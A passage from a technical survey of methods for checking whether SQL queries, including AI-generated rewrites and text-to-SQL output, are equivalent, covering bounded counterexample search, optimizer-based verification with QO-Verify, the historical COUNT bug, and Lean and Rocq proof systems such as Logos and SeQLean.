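SQLution refuted the last two pairs with a bound of 10. Its lead comes mostly from supporting more of SQL, such as `INTERSECT`, `EXCEPT` and `OFFSET`. On pairs that both SQLution and Polygon refuted, SQLution took a median of 8 milliseconds and Polygon took 47. None of the three tools supports window functions, which compute values such as ranks across related rows.

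### What a pass at bound b proves

A pass from VeriEQL or Polygon at bound b means that the two queries agree on every legal database with at most b rows per table. For SQLution, the limit is b distinct rows per table. In both cases, this assumes that the tool models SQL correctly and that the solver finishes. A pass does not show that the queries agree on larger databases, or even that a difference there is unlikely.

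The output of these tools can suggest a stronger guarantee than this. Ding and colleagues mention that checkers of this kind report "equivalent" by default when they run out of time. VeriEQL increases the bound step by step for ten minutes and reports "checked" if it has completed at least the first step, so "checked" may cover only tables with a single row. Of the 14,905 LeetCode pairs it marked as checked, it reached a bound of 5 for 71%, a bound of 10 for 28% and a bound of 100 for 3%. An agent that relies on such a result should record the bound with it.

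### Whether small databases are enough

The small-scope hypothesis holds that a small database is enough to expose most mistakes. He et al. trace it to *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (2019), which describes how to find the smallest part of a given database on which two queries still differ. In the paper's main example, 3 of the original 11 rows are enough to show the difference.

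The Spider results support the hypothesis, since four distinct rows per table exposed 269 of 271 faulty queries. He et al. also inspected 50 of the LeetCode pairs that VeriEQL had marked as checked, and all 50 were equivalent. But this sample is small, and if 5% of the checked pairs were faulty, a random sample of 50 would still contain no faulty pairs about 8% of the time.

The results were worse on a collection of 64 pairs from earlier research. VeriEQL marked 34 as checked, and He and colleagues found by hand that 7 of these were not equivalent. Two of the seven need more than 1,000 rows. One of these two pairs, reduced here to a single table, works like this:

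```
SELECT carrier_id FROM flights
GROUP BY carrier_id, year, month, day
HAVING COUNT(fid) > 1000

SELECT carrier_id FROM flights
GROUP BY carrier_id, day
HAVING COUNT(fid) > 1000
```

The first query finds airlines with more than 1,000 flights on a single date. The second adds up flights from all dates with the same day of the month, so an airline with 600 flights on 5 January and 600 on 5 February appears only in the second result. Both queries return nothing on a database with at most 1,000 flights, so a checker that starts with one row and works upwards runs out of time before it reaches a database on which they differ.

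SQLution's way of counting can help here if `flights` has no key, because two distinct rows with 600 copies each are then a counterexample. If `fid` is a primary key, every flight is a distinct row, so this way of counting has no advantage.

`LIMIT` can hide errors in the same way. Suppose a query joins two tables with `LIMIT 100`, and the rewrite drops the limit. With five rows per table, the join returns at most 25 rows, so the missing limit has no effect. An agent can look for large constants in `LIMIT` and in conditions on `COUNT`, and distrust a pass if the bound on rows is too small to reach them. A condition such as `HAVING SUM(price) > 1000` is less of a problem, since one order with a price of 1,001 satisfies it.

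For some kinds of query, searching every database up to a certain size without finding a difference proves that the two queries are equivalent. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* proves this for conjunctive queries that mix `DISTINCT` or `EXISTS` with ordinary counting of duplicates, on tables without NULL or duplicate rows. It is enough to search up to 2ʷ × s rows for each table, where s is the largest number of times either query uses the table, and w is the largest number of columns in one such use whose different values add copies to the answer.

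The shop's original query and rewrite C use each table once. Only different values of the customer number add copies to their answers, so w is 1 and the bound is two rows per table. If a checker tries all databases within this bound, including those that break the keys, and finds no difference, it has proved C correct for tables of any size. The bound is often higher than necessary. For one pair of queries it allows a counterexample of 16 rows, although three are enough.

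Searching only databases that satisfy the keys can require fewer rows, but no one knows whether a computable bound then exists for all such queries. One open case is counting the customers who have placed an order, which is essentially the shop's original query.

Checking queries on data that can contain NULL requires additional test databases. *How Can We Shrink the Family of Test Databases?* (Sternbach and Cohen, 2026) gives an example with two queries on a table of parents and children. The first query returns each parent-child pair where the child also has a child, and the second returns each pair where the parent has any child. Without NULL, the second query returns every pair that the first does. But if Alice has a son and her own parent is recorded as NULL, only the first query returns (NULL, Alice), because the second has to match the parent with itself and SQL doesn't treat NULL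 as equal to NULL.

An earlier theorem shows that, under set semantics, such one-sided questions can be settled by testing every way of replacing certain values in the frozen query with NULL. For this pair, that means testing 64 databases. Sternbach and Cohen prove that two are enough, and any database system can run the tests.

### Re-grading AI systems that write SQL

A text-to-SQL system turns a question in ordinary language into a query. Benchmarks usually grade it by running its query and a human-written "gold" query on one test database and comparing the results. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used a bounded checker to measure how often queries that pass this test still differ from the gold query.

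They took the output of ten systems on 1,533 questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark. For every query that had passed BIRD's own test, they searched for a counterexample with up to five rows per table, using a version of VeriEQL that they had extended to dates and text. They then ran each counterexample on SQLite and kept it only if the two queries returned different results, as they did for between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples. Some of the rest involved `LIMIT 1` on rows that tied in the sort order, where SQLite returned a different row from the one VeriEQL had predicted. In a second round, they tried the counterexamples found for each system on the queries of the other nine.

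All ten systems' scores fell by 10 to 14 percentage points. The leader under BIRD's test, CSC-SQL with the model XiYanSQL, fell from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth. Of its queries that had passed the test, 207 differed from the gold query. Across the ten systems, 15% to 21% of the queries that had passed differed. Searches that found a counterexample took less than four seconds on average. Raising the bound from one row to two exposed many more differences, but raising it beyond three exposed few more.

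One question asks for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where `-` and `+-` both mean a normal result. The gold query contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the text `'+-'` as false, so the condition excludes only `-`. On BIRD's data, the gold query and the generated one return the same date. The checker found a database with a single patient, whose result is `+-`, for which only the gold query returns a birthday.

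The gold query is wrong in this case, which was common. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the differences for CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL. The generated query was at fault in 26% and the question was ambiguous in 10%, while most of the rest came from faulty gold queries. The lost points therefore measure how often two queries that agree on a test database are not equivalent, rather than how often the AI systems were wrong. Equivalence is what matters for a rewrite, because the original query defines the right answer.

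These rates may not carry over to rewriting. A text-to-SQL system works without the gold query, whereas a rewriting system starts from the original and probably stays closer to it. On the other hand, BIRD's comparison ignores duplicate rows, so it would miss a mistake like the one in the shop's rewrite A. The checker also could not process about 5% of the queries that had passed.

That share was much larger on Spider 2.0, a benchmark with more complicated queries. The checker supported 61% of the passing queries by OmniSQL and 51% of those by GPT-5. It still lowered OmniSQL's score from 34.1% to 22.2% and GPT-5's from 42.2% to 36.3%. Just over half of the queries it could not process used window functions.

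## Using the database's own optimizer as a prover

If an optimizer's rewrite rules can turn one query into another, the two are equivalent, because each rule preserves the answer. In January 2026, Narasayya and Chaudhuri of Microsoft presented QO-Verify, which uses this idea to check AI rewrites. It uses the optimizer of Microsoft SQL Server, which has more than 325 rules according to the slides of their talk, *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify Soundness of LLM-Based Query Rewrites* (2026).

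Normally the optimizer applies its rules to a query to generate many other forms of it, then runs the one it estimates to be fastest. QO-Verify starts this search from both the original and the rewrite. It returns "true" if both searches reach the same form, and "unknown" otherwise.

### The memo

The paper's example joins three tables:

```
SELECT * FROM A, B, C
WHERE B.p = C.q AND A.x = B.y
```

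The optimizer has rules for swapping the two inputs of a join and for changing which tables it joins first. It stores every form it reaches in a data structure called the memo. The memo consists of groups, and all expressions in a group return the same rows. An expression is a single operation whose inputs are other groups:

| Group | Contents | Expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | read A |
| 2 | B | read B |
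| 3 | C | read C |
| 4 | A and B, joined on A.x = B.y | Join(1, 2), Join(2, 1) |
| 5 | B and C, joined on B.p = C.q | Join(2, 3), Join(3, 2) |
| 6 (root) | the whole query | Join(4, 3), Join(3, 4), Join(5, 1), Join(1, 5) |

Join(4, 3) stands for two complete forms of the query, because group 4 contains two ways to join A and B. The four expressions in the root group therefore stand for eight forms. The saving is much greater for larger queries. If a query joins ten tables in a chain, 340 expressions stand for about 2.5 million forms.

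### Comparing two memos

The slides compare this query with a differently written one:

```
SELECT * FROM B
JOIN C ON B.p = C.q
JOIN A ON B.y = A.x
```

(Strictly speaking, `SELECT *` puts A's columns first in one query and last in the other. The example ignores this.)

The slides show a memo with five groups for this query, here called R1 to R5. R1 reads B, R2 reads C and R3 reads A. R4 contains Join(R1, R2), and the root group R5 contains Join(R4, R3). The algorithm works as follows:

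1. Ask the optimizer for both memos, with cost-based pruning switched off. Pruning discards forms that look slow, but a slow form proves equivalence just as well as a fast one. QO-Verify also switches off time limits and the rules that choose physical methods, such as a hash join.
2. Compare the root groups, 6 and R5. Two groups match if any expression in one matches any expression in the other.
3. Two expressions match if they have the same operation and condition, and their input groups match in the same order. Join(4, 3) and Join(3, 4) have the condition B.p = C.q, while Join(R4, R3) has B.y = A.x, so these comparisons fail immediately. Join(5, 1) has the right condition, so the algorithm goes on to its inputs.
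4. Compare group 5 with R4. Join(2, 3) and Join(R1, R2) have the same condition, and both read B and then C. Compare group 1 with R3. Both read A. Everything matches, so QO-Verify returns "true" and stops.

The order of inputs matters because some joins, such as left joins, are not symmetric. For ordinary joins, the strict order doesn't cause missed matches, since the memo also contains the swapped version.

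The same groups come up repeatedly in such a comparison. In the first memo, for example, group 1 is an input of four different expressions. QO-Verify caches the result for each pair of groups and expressions below the root so that it never compares the same pair twice.

SQL Server has a related feature, `USE PLAN`, which takes a query and a plan and searches for a way to derive the plan from the query. Narasayya and Chaudhuri point out that a modified version could also check equivalence. However, it would have to reach one particular form of the rewrite, whereas QO-Verify accepts any form the two queries have in common.

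Most checks are fast, but some memos take a long time to build:

| Step | No search limit | SQL Server's default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Building one memo, median | 0.57 s | 0.41 s |
| Building one memo, 90th percentile | 17.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Comparing the memos, median | 0.03 s | 0.02 s |
| Comparing the memos, 90th percentile | 5.4 s | 0.48 s |
| Whole check, median | about 1.2 s | about 0.85 s |

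Without a limit, QO-Verify verified about 37% of the candidate rewrites. The default limit lowered that share by about two percentage points, which seems a good tradeoff for anyone checking many rewrites.

### Why aggregates and nested queries are easier for an optimizer

Suppose a query joins the shop's customers with their orders and adds up the prices for each customer `id`. An optimizer can add up the prices for each `customer_id` first and then join the totals with `customers`. This is correct because `id` is a key, so each total joins with only one customer. A solver-based prover has to derive this from the key constraint, a product of two row counts, and a definition of `SUM`, which many provers lack.

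An optimizer handles the whole step with a single rule. *A Framework for Testing Query Transformation Rules* (Elmongui, Narasayya and Ramamurthy, 2009) explains that the optimizer only has to check the rule's conditions, such as whether the query groups by the joining columns. The engineers reasoned about `SUM` when they designed the rule, and QO-Verify reuses their result. SQL Server has similar rules for outer joins and nested subqueries because business reports have needed them for decades.

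Before it builds a memo, the optimizer also puts queries into a more standard form. It replaces `A.x < 2+5` with `A.x < 7` and turns many nested subqueries into joins. This removes some differences between the two queries before the search begins. But an optimizer can't reason about arithmetic in general as an SMT solver can, so each kind of prover can miss equivalences that the other can prove.

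### A rewrite that needs a missing rule

If no chain of existing rules connects two equivalent queries, QO-Verify returns "unknown". Some of the missing rules are well known. IBM's DB2 can push a grouping below a `UNION ALL`, for instance, but this is not among SQL Server's logical rules. Narasayya and Chaudhuri also derived three less familiar rules from rewrites by language models. One of them comes from a query in TPC-DS, a standard benchmark of business queries. In simplified form, the query finds customers who bought something in both 2000 and 2001, and lists their totals for each year:

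```
WITH year_total AS (
  SELECT customer_id, year, SUM(price) AS total
  FROM sales WHERE year IN (2000, 2001)
  GROUP BY customer_id, year)
SELECT a.customer_id, a.total AS s2000, b.total AS s2001
FROM year_total AS a
JOIN year_total AS b ON a.customer_id = b.customer_id
WHERE a.year = 2000 AND b.year = 2001
```

The rewrite keeps the definition of `year_total` but reads it only once:

```
SELECT customer_id,
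  MAX(CASE WHEN year = 2000 THEN total END) AS s2000,
  MAX(CASE WHEN year = 2001 THEN total END) AS s2001
FROM year_total
WHERE customer_id IS NOT NULL
GROUP BY customer_id
HAVING COUNT(CASE WHEN year = 2000 THEN 1 END) > 0
   AND COUNT(CASE WHEN year = 2001 THEN 1 END) > 0
```

`CASE` returns the value after `THEN` if the year is right and NULL otherwise. Suppose `year_total` contains these rows:

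| customer_id | year | total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 | 50 |
| 1 | 2001 | 80 |
| 2 | 2000 | 30 |
| NULL | 2000 | 20 |
| NULL | 2001 | 10 |

Both queries return the single row (1, 50, 80). The following argument shows that they agree on any data:

1. `year_total` has at most one row per customer and year, because it groups by both.
2. The original therefore returns one row for each customer who has a row for both years. It drops the rows without a customer number, since NULL never matches in a join.
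3. The rewrite forms one group per customer, and the `HAVING` condition, which counts only values that are not NULL, keeps the groups with a row for both years. Grouping, unlike joining, puts the two NULL rows together, so the rewrite needs `IS NOT NULL` to drop them.
4. In each remaining group, the first `CASE` returns the total for 2000 on one row and NULL on the other. `MAX` ignores NULL, so it returns that total. `MIN` would do the same. The second `CASE` works in the same way for 2001.

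Requiring both totals to be non-NULL in the `HAVING` condition would be simpler but wrong. If all of a customer's prices for 2001 are missing, the total for that year is NULL, but the original query still returns that customer.

The benchmark version of this rewrite ran 3.6 times as fast on SQL Server. QO-Verify could not verify it because SQL Server's optimizer has no rule that turns a join of two grouped copies into one grouping with `CASE`. If SQL Server's engineers added the rule, QO-Verify could verify such rewrites, and the optimizer could also apply the rule without AI.

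Someone has to prove a new rule first, and a rewrite that matched on the test data is not always a safe basis for one. Another example in the paper computes a month's total sales and its sales under promotions. The original uses two separate sums, and the model's version uses one pass with `CASE ... ELSE 0`. If a month has sales but none under promotions, the original returns NULL for the promotional total and the printed rewrite returns 0, so the two are not equivalent. The rule that Narasayya and Chaudhuri derived from the rewrite correctly uses `ELSE NULL`.

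### The COUNT bug

When QO-Verify returns "true", it proves the two queries equivalent only if every rule it used is correct and the optimizer's code applies those rules correctly. Such mistakes are easy to make, as an error in a rule published in the 1980s shows.

In 1982, Won Kim published rules for unnesting, which means replacing a nested subquery with a join. At the time, database systems often reran a subquery for every row of the outer query. In one of Kim's examples, unnesting reduced disk page reads and writes from 3,050 to 615. Kim also gave a proof that the new queries were equivalent to the old ones.

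Two years later Werner Kiessling found a counterexample, which Ganski and Wong (1987), in *Optimization of Nested SQL Queries Revisited*, describe in detail. The query looks for parts whose quantity on hand, `qoh`, equals the number of shipments before 1980:

```
SELECT pnum FROM parts
WHERE qoh = (SELECT COUNT(shipdate) FROM supply
             WHERE supply.pnum = parts.pnum
               AND shipdate < '1980-01-01')
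```

Kim's method counts the shipments for all parts at once and then joins:

```
SELECT parts.pnum FROM parts
JOIN (SELECT pnum, COUNT(shipdate) AS ct FROM supply
      WHERE shipdate < '1980-01-01'
      GROUP BY pnum) AS t
ON parts.pnum = t.pnum
WHERE qoh = ct
```

On Kiessling's data, the queries give different answers:

| Part | On hand | Shipments before 1980 | Original returns it? | Kim's version returns it? |
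|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | no | no |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |

Part 8 had no shipments before 1980, so it has no group in the subquery and drops out of the join. `GROUP BY` never produces a group with no rows, so a count in Kim's version is never zero.

Ganski and Wong's repair uses an outer join between parts and shipments before counting, so that part 8 keeps a row with NULL in place of the shipment. `COUNT(shipdate)` ignores the NULL and returns 0. But the repair has pitfalls of its own:

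- `COUNT(*)` counts the row itself and returns 1.
- If the query applies the date condition after the outer join, part 8 disappears again, because its only shipment was in 1983.
- If `parts` lists a part twice, the outer join doubles its count, so the query has to remove duplicate part numbers first.

*Improved Unnesting Algorithms for Join Aggregate SQL Queries* (Muralikrishna, 1992) describes another repair, which keeps Kim's grouping, then uses an outer join and treats a missing count as zero. MySQL's optimizer has used a similar method, with a related bug. The MySQL bug report *unnesting scalar subquery containing count and having cond produces wrong result* (chen jiang, 2023) describes a subquery that counts matching rows and has the condition `HAVING cnt > 0`. If nothing matches, the condition rejects the count and the subquery should return NULL. With one unnesting option switched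 on, MySQL returned 0 because it replaced every missing count with zero, even when the condition had rejected the count. MySQL's developers fixed this in version 9.0.0.

If an optimizer contained Kim's rule, QO-Verify would find a common form for the two queries about parts and return "true". Running both queries on the same system might not reveal the error either, since the optimizer could apply the faulty rule to the original query too and return the same wrong answer twice. A bounded checker has its own model of SQL and does not depend on the optimizer's rules. It would need only a tiny database to refute Kim's rewrite, as the example in *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* has one row with a quantity of 0 in the first table and no rows in the second. It is therefore sensible to run such a checker on the pairs that QO-Verify has verified.

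### Faulty rules in current optimizers

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *An Extensible and Verifiable Language for Query Rewrite Rules* that formal proofs of optimizer rules are rare. They wrote 33 of the 91 core rules of the optimizer Calcite in a new language, RuleScript, and the prover QED verified all 33, each within five seconds. A RuleScript rule has placeholders for tables, conditions and functions, so a single proof covers every query to which the rule applies. For example, one of their own rules filters customers before adding up their orders. This is correct only if the filter doesn't depend on the totals, which the rule ensures by giving the filter's placeholder no access to them.

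Pan and colleagues left out the other 58 rules because they simplify single expressions or involve sorting, window functions or sampling, which QED does not support. The proofs cover only the RuleScript versions of the rules, not Calcite's original Java code or the adapters that translate RuleScript for a particular database system.

Engineers can test a rule's code by running many queries with the rule on and off and comparing the results. Elmongui and colleagues developed this method for single rules and for pairs, since rules can interact. With 325 rules, there are 52,650 pairs.

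Mang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs*, instead use a prover to generate tests. Their tool, Argus, works in four steps:

1. A program generates a query template with placeholders for tables or expressions.
2. A language model writes other templates that should be equivalent to it.
3. The prover SQLSolver checks each pair, treating the placeholders as ordinary tables and columns. Argus discards every pair that SQLSolver can't prove.
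4. Argus fills the placeholders of a proved pair with thousands of different pieces of SQL and runs both queries on a database system. If the results differ, the system has a bug.

In three months, Argus found 41 bugs in five systems that other researchers had already tested heavily. Of these, 36 were logic bugs, which cause wrong answers without an error message: 18 in Dolt, 8 in MySQL, 5 in TiDB, 4 in DuckDB and 1 in PostgreSQL. In the PostgreSQL case, an outer join had no matching rows, so a column computed in a subquery should have been NULL. PostgreSQL returned 2, the length of a list built from 3, 2 and a missing value. It had apparently computed the length after the join instead of before it. The developers fixed the bug within a day.

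The prover was essential. When Mang and colleagues used GPT-5 instead to judge equivalence, the first 20 bug reports for DuckDB were all false alarms. In a separate sample, GPT-5 was wrong about only 1 in 20 template pairs, but real bugs in a mature database system are much rarer than such errors.

Other testing methods also keep finding errors. *Detecting DBMS Bugs by Constructing Equivalent Representations of Intermediate Query Results* (2026) reports 54 logic bugs in MySQL, MariaDB, Percona and OceanBase, 19 of which involve subqueries. Ding and colleagues mention that counterexample searches have exposed optimizer bugs in Calcite and MySQL.

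Only some of these bugs would matter to a checker like QO-Verify, because it never runs the queries. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations* (2026) describes two bugs in MySQL, one that would matter and one that wouldn't. In the first, the optimizer rewrote a condition incorrectly, so a checker built on that optimizer could have certified a wrong rewrite. The second was in the code that executes `INTERSECT`, which treated NULL as equal to 0. This gives users wrong answers but doesn't add an incorrect form of the query to the optimizer's memo.

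Argus did not test SQL Server, so its results don't indicate how often QO-Verify might be wrong. Millions of people rely on SQL Server's rules every day, which makes a serious error in a common rule unlikely. But QO-Verify switches off pruning, so it also uses forms that the optimizer would normally discard. Errors in those forms could have gone unnoticed for longer.

Solver-based provers can also have bugs. While developing Argus, Mang and colleagues found 10 bugs in SQLSolver and QED, and the developers quickly fixed them all. An early version of SQLSolver "proved" that a query that always returns false is equivalent to one that can return true. Mang and colleagues suggest that such errors go unnoticed because researchers test their provers on small collections of query pairs, such as the roughly 200 equivalent pairs from Calcite.

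## Proofs written by AI and checked by a proof assistant

The bugs that Mang and colleagues found in SQLSolver and QED show that a solver-based prover is only as reliable as its own code. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (the current name of Coq) reduces how much code users must trust. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it, so an unreliable language model can safely be used to search for proofs.

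The kernel and the formal definition of SQL must still be correct. A proof based on a wrong definition doesn't show that the queries are equivalent in the user's database. The program that translates the two queries into the formal language must also preserve their meaning, and usually nobody has proved that it does. The model must not be able to make the proof easier by changing the theorem or adding assumptions. Lean has a command that lists every assumption a proof depends on.

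### All the answers a query may give

Logos, the 2026 system by Ke and colleagues, uses a language model to write Rocq proofs about pairs of SQL queries. It defines a query's meaning on a given database as the set of all outcomes SQL permits. Each outcome is either an ordered list of rows or an error.

On the shop's data, `SELECT * FROM customers` has six possible outcomes, one for each order of the three rows. `SELECT id FROM customers ORDER BY name LIMIT 1` has two, because the two Anns, customers 1 and 2, tie for first and the query may return either.

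Two queries are equivalent in Logos if they can return the same lists of rows and the same errors on every legal database. This makes `ORDER BY id` and `ORDER BY id, name` equivalent when `id` is a primary key, although SQLSolver rejects the pair.

The definition is stricter than an optimizing agent needs. If a rewrite sorts the customers by name and then by `id` before applying `LIMIT 1`, it always returns customer 1. That is a correct answer to the original query, but the original could also return customer 2, so Logos treats the two queries as different. Ke and colleagues mention a 1993 model by Neil Coburn and Grant Weddell that requires only that every possible result of the implementation also be a possible result of the request.

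Errors count as outcomes because a rewrite can hide or introduce them. Suppose a query lists each customer with their order number, using a subquery as a single value:

```
SELECT name, (SELECT order_id FROM orders
              WHERE customer_id = id)
FROM customers
```

Customer 1 has two orders, so the subquery returns two rows and the whole query fails. A rewrite with `MAX(order_id)` returns a result. Logos treats these queries as different unless a constraint limits each customer to one order. It also offers a stricter form of equivalence, under which neither query may fail on any legal database.

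### The Discourse rewrite under LIMIT 20

The Discourse rewrite replaces `IN` with a join:

```
SELECT u.* FROM users AS u
WHERE u.active IS TRUE AND u.id IN
  (SELECT g.user_id FROM group_users AS g
   WHERE g.group_id = 8861)
LIMIT 20

SELECT u.* FROM users AS u
JOIN group_users AS g ON u.id = g.user_id
WHERE g.group_id = 8861 AND u.active IS TRUE
LIMIT 20
```

Suppose 21 active users belong to the group. The proof first leaves out the limit:

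1. For each active user u, let N(u) be the number of rows that record u as a member of group 8861. The original returns u once if N(u) is above 0, and the rewrite returns u N(u) times. The schema allows only one row per group and user, so N(u) is 0 or 1 and the two bags are equal.
2. Neither query sorts its rows, so both permit every order of the 21 users, which is about 5 × 10¹⁹ lists. The two sets of lists are equal. None of the conditions can cause an error, so the sets of errors are equal too.
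3. `LIMIT 20` keeps the first 20 rows of each list. Applying it to two equal sets of lists gives two equal sets again.

The proof therefore shows that both queries have the same 21 legal answers if order is ignored, each leaving out one user. A checker that picked one answer for each query might pick answers that leave out different users and wrongly report a difference.

Step 2 applies a result about bags to ordered lists, which is not always valid. The shop's customers sorted by ascending `id` and by descending `id` form the same bag, but with `LIMIT 1` the first query returns customer 1 and the second returns customer 3. Ke and colleagues prove that the step is valid if both queries are "bag closed", meaning that if a query can produce some rows in one order, it can produce them in any order. Under this condition, two queries are equivalent exactly when they can produce the same bags and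 the same errors.

Reading a table, joining and grouping produce bag-closed results because SQL does not specify their row order. Sorting generally does not produce such results. Filtering rows and choosing columns keep whatever order the rows already had, so the proof depends on where those rows come from. In the Discourse queries, they come from an unsorted table in one case and an unsorted join in the other.

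This lets Logos use counting arguments for most of a query and reason about order only where it matters. Of its 243 equivalence proofs, 58 use such a step from bags to lists.

### How the agent finds a proof

Logos processes a pair of queries as follows:

1. SQLGlot, a program that translates between SQL dialects, converts both queries to a common form. Calcite works out the types of all columns, and a third program writes the queries, the constraints and the theorem in Rocq.
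2. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol in the tests, predicts whether the queries are equivalent.
3. If it predicts that they are not, it has to propose a legal database on which they differ and prove the difference. It has up to three rounds for this.
4. If it predicts that they are, it writes a proof, submits it to Rocq, reads the error messages and revises the draft.
5. The Rocq kernel checks the finished proof separately from the agent. If the agent runs out of time, the result is "unknown".

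A wrong prediction in step 2 wastes time but cannot produce a false certificate. The agent also cannot change the theorem, because Logos fixes it in step 1.

Proving everything from the definition of SQL would take a great deal of work, so Ke and colleagues supply a library of more than 2,000 proved lemmas. Some concern the structure of queries, such as the lemma that two successive column selections can be merged into one. Others concern arithmetic, NULL and grouping under the schema's constraints, or allow the agent to replace a subquery inside a larger query with an equivalent one. Of the 243 equivalence proofs, 224 use the library directly.

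To show that two queries are not equivalent, the agent has to prove that one permits a result the other does not. Getting different results from them on one database is not enough if both results are legal answers to both queries.

If the Discourse schema had no uniqueness constraint, a database that recorded one active user twice as a member of the group would show that the two queries are not equivalent. The original query would return one row, while the join would return two.

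Logos also reports non-equivalence without such a database if the output columns do not match, for instance in their types. This simpler test probably accounts for more than half of its 95 non-equivalence results, because 53 of the pairs on which Logos succeeded or timed out apparently never reached the agent.

The translation in step 1 is the weakest part of the process. SQLGlot cannot guarantee that a query keeps its meaning when it is translated between dialects, and Ke and colleagues warn that some results may be wrong for this reason. The kernel cannot detect such a mistake because it receives only the translated queries.

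### An hour per proof

Logos had up to four hours for each pair. It took a median of 60.5 minutes, compared with 1.7 seconds for SQLSolver and 1.4 seconds for QED. Each median covers only the pairs that tool solved, and Logos solved more pairs than either of the others.

The agent worked on 332 pairs for a total of 563 hours. It submitted 53,565 drafts to Rocq, about 161 per pair, and 50,841 of them did not compile. But compiling drafts took only 12.4% of the agent's time. The model's reasoning and the coordination of the search took the other 87.6%, so a faster proof checker would save little time. Ke and colleagues suggest ready-made proofs for common patterns, better selection of lemmas and a way to recheck only the changed parts of a draft.

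An SMT solver would be faster, but existing solvers have no built-in theory that combines sets of permitted row orders with SQL's rules for types, NULL and aggregates.

An hour is too long for a query that runs once, but it may be acceptable for a nightly report or for a general rewrite rule that an optimizer will apply many times. The search is also partly random, so a pair that times out once may succeed on another attempt. Anyone can recheck a finished proof without the model, and Ke and colleagues limited this final check to seven minutes.

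### SeQLean: a fixed program first, then a model

Gadgil, Gupta and Nair (2026), in *SeQLean*, use Lean and ask a language model only when a fixed proof program has failed. They designed the system for AI that translates questions into SQL. A model writes two different queries for the same question, and SeQLean tries to prove that they agree. If it succeeds, both are probably right, since two wrong queries would agree only if they were wrong in the same way. The same check applies to a query and its rewrite.

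SeQLean defines a table as a finite set of rows and each SQL operation as a function on such sets. Its developers prove the algebraic laws from these definitions. UDP also runs in Lean, but Gadgil and colleagues counted 39 laws that it assumes without proof.

The fixed program, `sql_equiv`, first looks for a small database on which the queries differ. It then tries several proof methods, roughly from fastest to slowest, and undoes each one that fails. The most general method restates the claim as "a row is in the first answer exactly when it is in the second". A filter becomes "and", a union becomes "or", and a join becomes "there exist rows such that". The result is a logical statement about the stored tables, which Lean's general proof search can often settle.

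Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, helps with arithmetic that solvers handle badly. SeQLean proves these two queries equivalent:

```
SELECT sensor FROM readings GROUP BY sensor
HAVING AVG(x*x) >= AVG(x)*AVG(x)

SELECT sensor FROM readings GROUP BY sensor
```

The condition never removes a group, because the difference between the two sides is the variance of x, which is never negative. QED cannot prove this, and VeriEQL can confirm it only for a few rows. If `sql_equiv` lacks a mathematical fact, a person or a model can add it as a lemma. Gadgil and colleagues do this for a similar condition on two columns, which needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

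The variance example also shows how much a proof depends on the formal definition. SeQLean treats `FLOAT` columns as exact fractions, while real databases round, so the two queries can give different results even though the proof is correct. For example, if a group has three rows with x = 0.1, double-precision arithmetic gives an average slightly above 0.1. Its square is then slightly larger than the average of the squares, so the first query drops the group and the second keeps it.

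If `sql_equiv` finds nothing, a language model receives the theorem, up to 200 relevant definitions and lemmas, and Lean's error messages from earlier attempts. It has five attempts to write a proof or propose a counterexample, and Lean checks each one. The model may also reply "UNPROVABLE", so it doesn't have to invent a proof for a pair that lacks a necessary constraint.

Gadgil and colleagues tested SeQLean on pairs from Calcite's optimizer tests and on the 64 pairs from earlier research that He and colleagues had used:

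| | Calcite | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 397 | 64 |
| Equivalent according to He and colleagues | 393 | 35 |
| Proved by `sql_equiv` | 110 | 26 |
| Proved only with the model's help | 2 | 1 |
| Refuted by the fixed search | 0 | 8 |
| Refuted only with the model's help | 0 | 7 |
| Uses SQL that SeQLean does not support | 136 | 9 |
| Ran out of time | 128 | 13 |
| Search ended without a result | 21 | 0 |

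The model added only three proofs but was more useful for finding counterexamples. It may have added so few partly because it had only five attempts and 700 seconds per pair, whereas Logos's agent had almost four hours.

The zeros for Calcite leave out 15 counterexamples that the search returned and Gadgil and colleagues later withdrew. Lean had confirmed that the formal queries give different answers on each counterexample, but none of the 15 pairs is among the four that are really non-equivalent. The search ignores declared keys and foreign keys, so it can return databases that the schema forbids. Gadgil and colleagues also blame errors in the translation from SQL to Lean. They noticed the problem only because the correct verdicts for these pairs were already known, which is not the case for a new rewrite.

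Gadgil and colleagues argue that this kind of error can make SeQLean miss a true equivalence but not prove a false one, yet its treatment of duplicates can make it prove a false one. SeQLean compares answers as sets, which ignores how many times each row appears. They justify this on the grounds that stored tables rarely contain duplicate rows. The shop's tables contain none, but the original query and rewrite A still return Ann a different number of times, so a valid Lean proof can certify A as equivalent to the original.

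SeQLean also cannot detect differences in row order, because `ORDER BY` has no effect on its answers. It does not accept `LIMIT`, so it cannot take the Discourse pair as input.

SeQLean also edits the text of a query before Lean parses it, for example by deleting `IS NOT FALSE` from a condition. `WHERE active IS NOT FALSE` keeps rows where `active` is NULL, but `WHERE active` drops them, so this deletion is safe only where NULL cannot occur.

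SeQLean's approach suits long queries. One pair of queries reads thirty tables, one for each day of a month, and Lean checked the proof in about ninety seconds on a laptop. But the two versions differ only in the names of intermediate results, so the proof required little reasoning. SeQLean can also report which constraints a rewrite depends on.

### Asking a model for a verdict without a proof

Asking a language model whether two queries are equivalent and accepting its answer is much simpler, and it works for any SQL feature. *SQLGovernor* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model-based toolkit, already in production use, that includes a component for checking equivalence.

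Singh and Bedathur (2024), in *Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?*, tested five models of the time on three collections of query pairs. The pairs from Calcite's tests are all equivalent, so they cannot reveal a bias towards "equivalent". The second collection pairs reference queries from the Spider benchmark with queries by an AI system, and the third pairs students' answers to a difficult database assignment with the instructors' solutions. With a simple prompt, the models identified the following shares of the Spider and assignment pairs correctly:

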